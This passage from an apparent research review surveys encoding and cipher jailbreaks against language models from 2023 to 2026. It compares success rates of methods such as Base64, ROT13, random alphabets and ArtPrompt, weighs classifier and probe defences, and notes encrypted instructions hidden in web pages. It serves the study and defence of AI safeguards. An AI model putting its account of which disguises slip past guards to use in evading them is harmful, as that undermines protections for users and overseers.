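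In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two guards with an exchange classifier. It reads the prompt first, then each new batch of the reply together with the prompt. Their existing input guard already worked well in this role, so they did not need special training data. Checking the reply with this larger model took about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of guards.

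A later design saves money by dividing the work into two stages. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms without much harm, because they lead only to a second check. In the production version, the first stage is a probe on the main model's activations, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

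People tried to break each system by getting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The table shows how many methods got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
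| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear. The improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few serious jailbreaks: 13 in 695,000 attempts on the separate guards and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. At the separate guards' rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four on average, and two or fewer roughly one time in five. The two systems also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. All three newer systems had lower rates than the separate guards, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

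Expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe avoids the decode gap in a different way, by using the main model's own reading of the message. It takes the activations *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on at each token, multiplies each by a learned weight, and turns the sum into a probability of harm:

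probability of harm = σ( *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b* )

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on labelled examples, and σ is again the logistic function. The model already computes the activations to write its reply, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

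A probe nearly matched a guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

A probe can detect only what the model represents, so it does badly on ciphers that the model cannot read. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The probe scored 99.90% on plain text, about 60% on the unreadable ciphers and up to 98.85% once the model had learned them.

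A cipher that a model cannot read at all poses little threat, but one that it partly understands is more worrying, because the model might recover enough to give a harmful answer while the signal stays weak. The experiment compared models before and after they had learned the ciphers, not partway through. The models also learned the ciphers through fine-tuning, and a code learned from examples in the prompt may produce a weaker signal, as Frank's measurements in small models suggest.

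Probes also raise false alarms over technical vocabulary. A few striking words can raise the score enough that a biologist's routine question may look dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the score over 16 tokens at a time. *Segment-Level Coherence* requires several stretches of text to support a verdict. With false alarms fixed at 1%, its method raised the detection rate for harmful exchanges by about 36% relative to earlier probes. Long professional conversations full of specialist terms still caused errors. Even a 1% rate would mean 99 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless requests in the earlier illustration.

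### Refusing all encoded text

A developer could avoid most of these difficulties by refusing any message that looks encoded. This check would take little compute and would work without decoding the message, but it would also block many people with ordinary reasons for using encodings. Programmers paste Base64 from emails and error logs, security analysts decode suspicious scripts, and students practise Morse code or the Caesar cipher. A broad definition of "encoded" would block still more people, such as Hindi speakers who type in Latin letters.

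In the illustration with 10,000 encoded requests, a blanket refusal blocks all 9,900 harmless ones. Without a guard, the attack by Huang and colleagues succeeded on 73.8% of harmful requests, so the refusal prevents about 74 jailbreaks and blocks 134 harmless requests for each one prevented. The GPT-4o mini guard prevents about 9 jailbreaks and blocks 1,188 harmless requests, or 132 for each. By this measure, the guard was hardly more selective than refusing everything. The comparison slightly understates its selectivity, because each harmful request had six attempts to get past the guard, while each harmless one had a single chance to be flagged.

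Whether a blanket refusal is worthwhile depends on the service. A library's chatbot that gives opening hours has little need to read Base64, and its users would hardly notice the restriction. The same rule would remove a useful ability from a general assistant or a coding tool. Anthropic's input guard is narrower. It blocks attempts to set up a private code but still allows simple requests to decode a string. Limiting the guards to a few severe dangers narrows their effect further.

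An overall refusal rate can hide how much a defence affects people who use encodings. If one message in 10,000 were encoded, a guard could refuse every encoded message and raise the overall rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

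## Success rates from 2023 to 2026

Models, guards and disguises have all changed since 2023. The cleanest way to measure how these changes affect jailbreak success would be to send the same disguised requests to old and new models and have one judge assess all the replies. Researchers have seldom done this, even for two generations of the same model. Most of the useful evidence comes from narrower comparisons that keep either the attack or the test set the same.

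### Older attacks on newer models

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues, who designed WordGame, also tested four older methods on five models. They used all 520 AdvBench requests and allowed up to five attempts at each, except with Puzzler, which does not support repeated attempts.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | 76% | 77% | 90% | 47% | 14% |
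| ArtPrompt | 72% | 37% | 79% | 44% | 12% |
| Puzzler | 57% | 56% | 65% | 57% | 12% |
| DrAttack | 78% | 47% | 87% | 54% | 36% |

Claude 3 had the lowest attack success rate for every method. The gap between it and GPT-4 was largest for word substitution, which succeeded on 401 of 520 requests to GPT-4 and 75 of 520 to Claude 3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack that used to work well had largely stopped working on the newest models.

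The table compares different companies' models at one date, so it can't show a decline over time. Some of Claude 3's resistance may also have come from outside the model. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic ran an automated system that could flag a prompt, and the model would then answer more cautiously or not at all. The GPT-4 judge sometimes accepted replies that confused a substitute word with its ordinary meaning, which would inflate the figures in the top row. The paper also reports an average of 12.4 attempts for DrAttack on GPT-3.5, despite setting a limit of five.

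An older result suggests that Anthropic had made progress. In 2023, Claude v1.3 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-4 when Wei and colleagues disguised only the sensitive phrases in each request. A year later, Claude resisted this general kind of disguise much better than GPT-4 did. The methods and requests differed, so the size of the change is uncertain.

Meta's models can be compared more closely because Zhang and colleagues tested two generations of Llama, allowing at least 25 attempts. The success rate of ArtPrompt, which draws words in symbols, fell from 62% on Llama 2 to 15% on Llama 3. The success rate of DrAttack, which splits sentences into phrases, fell only from 67% to 55%.

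### Eleven encodings in one test

Huang and colleagues used 11 attacks from earlier papers as a baseline for their random alphabets. These included Base64, ROT13, leetspeak, Morse code, the Caesar cipher, the grid cipher and SelfCipher. They tried each attack on every request and counted the request as a success if any of the 11 worked. The pooled rate is therefore at least as high as the rate for the best single attack.

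| Test set | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, 50 requests | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 18% |
| HarmBench, 320 requests | 40% | 28% | 21% | 15% | 28% |

In the AdvBench row, two Claude models resisted all 11 attacks on all 50 requests. This looks like a steep decline in success rates from 2023, when Base64 alone succeeded on 38% of requests to Claude v1.3 and the Caesar cipher produced unsafe replies from GPT-4 to 73% of requests about crime. Part of the drop reflects stricter counting, since people removed vague and incorrect answers from the results. But stricter counting alone is unlikely to explain a fall to zero when 11 attacks were tried on each request.

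With the same models, attacks and judging, the success rate against Claude 3 Opus was higher on HarmBench, at 28%, or about 89 of the 320 requests. Chance can't explain the difference. If the true rate had been 28% on both sets, the probability of no successes in the other set's 50 requests would have been less than one in ten million.

The choice of requests must have affected the success rates. AdvBench dates from 2023 and researchers had used it heavily, so developers may have trained their models on similar requests. HarmBench also includes requests for copyrighted text, and Huang and colleagues counted any attempt to produce that text as a success. A model might treat such a request as less serious than one for a weapon. A breakdown of the pooled rate by type of request would help to separate these explanations, but the paper does not give one.

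Success rates for GPT-4o also depend on which release the researchers tested, because OpenAI updated the model without changing its name. One example is TAP, a non-cipher attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request. Huang and colleagues cite a reported success rate of 94% for TAP on an early release, but they measured 34% on the August 2024 release. They attribute the difference to stronger safety tuning.

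A known code may also work again in a different prompt. Chen and colleagues still included Base64, Morse code and the Caesar shift in the pool of ciphers they used against the models of 2025. The low success rates of 2024 therefore show only that developers had made models much more resistant to certain prompts that used these codes, not to every prompt that could use them.

### Codes that earlier models could not read

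While the best-known attacks grew less effective, models became able to read more codes. GPT-4 often misread ROT13 in 2023, but GPT-4o read it well a year later, and by then several models could also learn a random alphabet from the prompt.

In tests by Huang and colleagues, resistance to old codes gave models little protection against new ones. On the HarmBench requests, the 11 older attacks together succeeded 21% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while random alphabets succeeded 86% of the time. The older attacks had 11 attempts per request and the random alphabets had up to 20, a difference too small to explain the gap. Against GPT-4o, the rates were 28% and 59%, but the random alphabets had up to 40 attempts per request.

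Huang and colleagues also claim that their attack jailbreaks more capable models more severely. Their final rates on HarmBench give this only weak support:

| Developer | Model | Random alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | 82% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 78% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 64% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 59% |

Jailbreaks succeeded slightly less often on Opus than on Haiku, and on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini, even though Opus and GPT-4o were the more capable models. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that stronger models can use harder codes. This gives attackers more codes to choose from, but safety training still affects how often those codes work.

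Government testing produced a similar result. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, compares models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The competition covered many kinds of attack, so the figure isn't specific to ciphers. AISI does say that greater ability could make a system easier to attack with encodings, because the user and the model could converse in a code that a weaker monitoring model can't read. It found that the strength of a system's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into them.

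### Small open models in late 2026

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* compares disguises with other jailbreaks. It covers Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 14B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models' replies date from 1 November 2026, but the models all first appeared in 2024 or earlier. Each has 14 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. The researchers ran the models on their own equipment without guard models.

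Each model received 250 prompts, 50 from each of five attack families. The disguised prompts used leetspeak, Base64, ROT13, Pig Latin, separated letters or other languages. The table gives the share of replies across all seven models that the Phi-4 judge labelled harmful or partly harmful, and the lowest and highest rates for a single model.

| Family | All models | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
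| Disguise | 62.3% | 56–72% |
| Hypothetical or fictional framing | 53.4% | 18–94% |
| Role play | 14.0% | 2–62% |
| Commands to override the rules | 8.0% | 0–36% |
| Direct request | 7.7% | 0–46% |

Most of the successes with disguises were partial. About 218 of 350 replies to disguised requests counted as successes, but the judge rated only 25 (7.1%) as fully harmful. Disguises still had the highest rate of fully harmful replies. The other four families together produced 20 out of 1,400 (1.4%).

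The seven models had surprisingly similar rates for disguised requests, between 56% and 72%, even though Mistral 7B answered 46% of direct requests and four of the others answered none. Perhaps none of the developers had covered these disguises well in safety training, or the judge may have tended to label half-decoded text as partly harmful whichever model wrote it. The preliminary human check found much less harm than the judge did, which makes the second explanation more plausible, though the checker was not an expert.

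On the same 50 prompts, disguises succeeded 64% of the time against Llama 3 and 60% of the time against both Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, a difference of two requests. The decline that Zhang and colleagues found between Llama 2 and Llama 3 therefore seems not to have continued, at least in Meta's smaller models and with these disguises.

The researchers also tried simple defences on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using ten disguised prompts and ten role-play prompts. Instructions to refuse harmful requests in any encoding or role reduced the number of successes from 10 to 2 on Mistral and from 9 to 1 on Llama. Having the model paraphrase each prompt first also reduced Llama's count from 9 to 1, but raised Mistral's from 10 to 12. The study counted successes with a faulty search for refusal phrases, and did not check whether the instructions made the models refuse harmless requests. The counts suggest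 only that a defence that suits one model may not suit another.

### What developers report for current models

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, so 8.5% got past refusal. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, and 41% got past.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company tests the model without the public service's safeguards. One test uses a fixed set of prompts that other models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI groups its results by type of harm (biological, violent or cyber), not by type of disguise, so they do not show whether encoded requests succeed more or less often than other jailbreaks.

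A fixed set of this kind favours the newer model. Suppose two models are equally safe, and each fails on a different random 10% of 1,000 prompts. If a tester keeps only the 100 prompts that defeated the older model, the older model will refuse none of them and the newer one about 90. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected older models to have lower refusal rates for this reason. Half of the prompts in its set came from an attacking model not used in Astra's training, which tests whether Astra learned more than the habits of a single attacker. But that attacker also targeted earlier GPT models, so Astra still has an advantage.

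A second test is fairer to the older models. The attacker converses with the model and adapts to its replies, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the permitted attempts. Astra also did better than its predecessors on this test, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

Other developers use different measures. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. Its jailbreak test counts only requests that the model would otherwise have refused. If a model answers 20 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests and a jailbreak gets it to answer 8 more, the jailbreak's success rate on this measure is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Counting every harmful answer would give 28%.

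Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now lists cards for models up to Gemini 4 Argon. The company's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports scores from automated safety tests as increases or decreases relative to an earlier model. These scores show whether a model improved, but not how often it fails.

### How long a jailbreak takes to find

Success rates don't measure how much work an attack takes. AISI measures this by timing how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 the experts had found one for every system they had tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

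An expert took about 10 minutes to get one system to answer requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Both attacks succeeded, so a count of systems broken would show no improvement, although the second took about 40 times as long. AISI does not name the systems. They may come from different developers, in which case the increase partly reflects a difference between companies.

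Biological misuse is also among the best-defended subjects. AISI found that other harmful requests were often much easier to jailbreak, sometimes on the same model, and that basic public jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Open models had improved least, because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals and disable any guard.

### Protection around the model

Tests in 2023 mainly measured what a model had learned to refuse, but by 2026 the result often depended on the system around the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A disguised request could therefore fail on Fable and succeed on Mythos, even though both can read it equally well.

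The effect of guards also depends on the subject. The guards that Sharma and colleagues tested blocked most jailbreaks about chemical weapons, but they might have made little difference on subjects their rules didn't cover.

A developer can also add a classifier after a particular jailbreak becomes known, which can make a published attack obsolete within weeks. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocks one such technique in over 99% of cases. This figure does not measure how well the classifier would handle an unfamiliar disguise.

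OpenAI looks for such weaknesses before release. According to its system card for GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Astra then had to pass tests based on jailbreaks from earlier rounds, to check that old attacks had not started working again.

Although the overall shift has been towards outer safeguards, OpenAI describes strengthening the classifiers around GPT-5.6 and then, for Astra, investing further in the model's own refusals. It also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. The same message could therefore get an answer on one account and a refusal on another, which makes tests harder for outside researchers to repeat.

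Reports in August 2026 described encrypted instructions hidden in web pages that AI assistants read. Checking only the user's message would miss these instructions.

Stronger outer safeguards also block more harmless requests. SecurityBrief UK reports that Fable 5 has a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so its classifiers may block a prompt they can't clearly classify as safe. Blocking such prompts could partly explain a low jailbreak success rate.

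### Why the results do not form one trend

The results for Claude models show what happens if one puts the published rates in order:

| Year | Model | Disguise | Attempts at each request | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Claude v1.3 | Base64 | 1 | 38% |
| 2024 | Claude 3 | Word substitution | Up to 5 | 14% |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 older attacks | 1 with each | 21% |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Random alphabets | Up to 20 | 86% |
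| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Choice of 21 ciphers | Up to 10 | 68% |

The success rates fall, rise and fall again, but no two of them measure the same thing. The disguise, the number of attempts and the judges change from row to row, and most rows use different requests.

Even the same method on the same models can give conflicting results. Chang and colleagues, who created Puzzler, reported an average success rate of 96.6% on four closed models and 17.0% on two versions of Llama 2. When Zhang and colleagues ran it later in 2024, it succeeded on 56% to 65% of requests to three of those closed models and 57% of requests to Llama 2. Companies update closed models, so a change in safety training could explain the lower rates there, but it could not explain the higher rate on Llama 2, whose parameters were already public and fixed. Differences in requests, judging or how the researchers ran the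 method must account for at least part of the discrepancy.

The definition of a harmful answer also changes. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes safeguards that block much the same exchanges as those for Fable 5 but allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. An ordinary request for such help on Fable 5.1 might have counted as a jailbreak if it had succeeded on Fable 5. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change too, and that readers should generally not compare scores across its system cards.

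Companies and outside testers can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that in June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again, it published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and its criteria include how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do and how widely it applies. The scale covers only cybersecurity, but a shared scale like it would at least help people distinguish trivial successes from dangerous ones.

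Published research is also a biased sample of attacks, because researchers who invent a disguise usually test it on current models and publish if it works. High success rates therefore keep appearing even while older disguises fail. Reading only the headline rates in new papers would make it seem that models had not improved since 2023, while repeatedly testing Base64 in its original form would probably make the problem seem almost solved.
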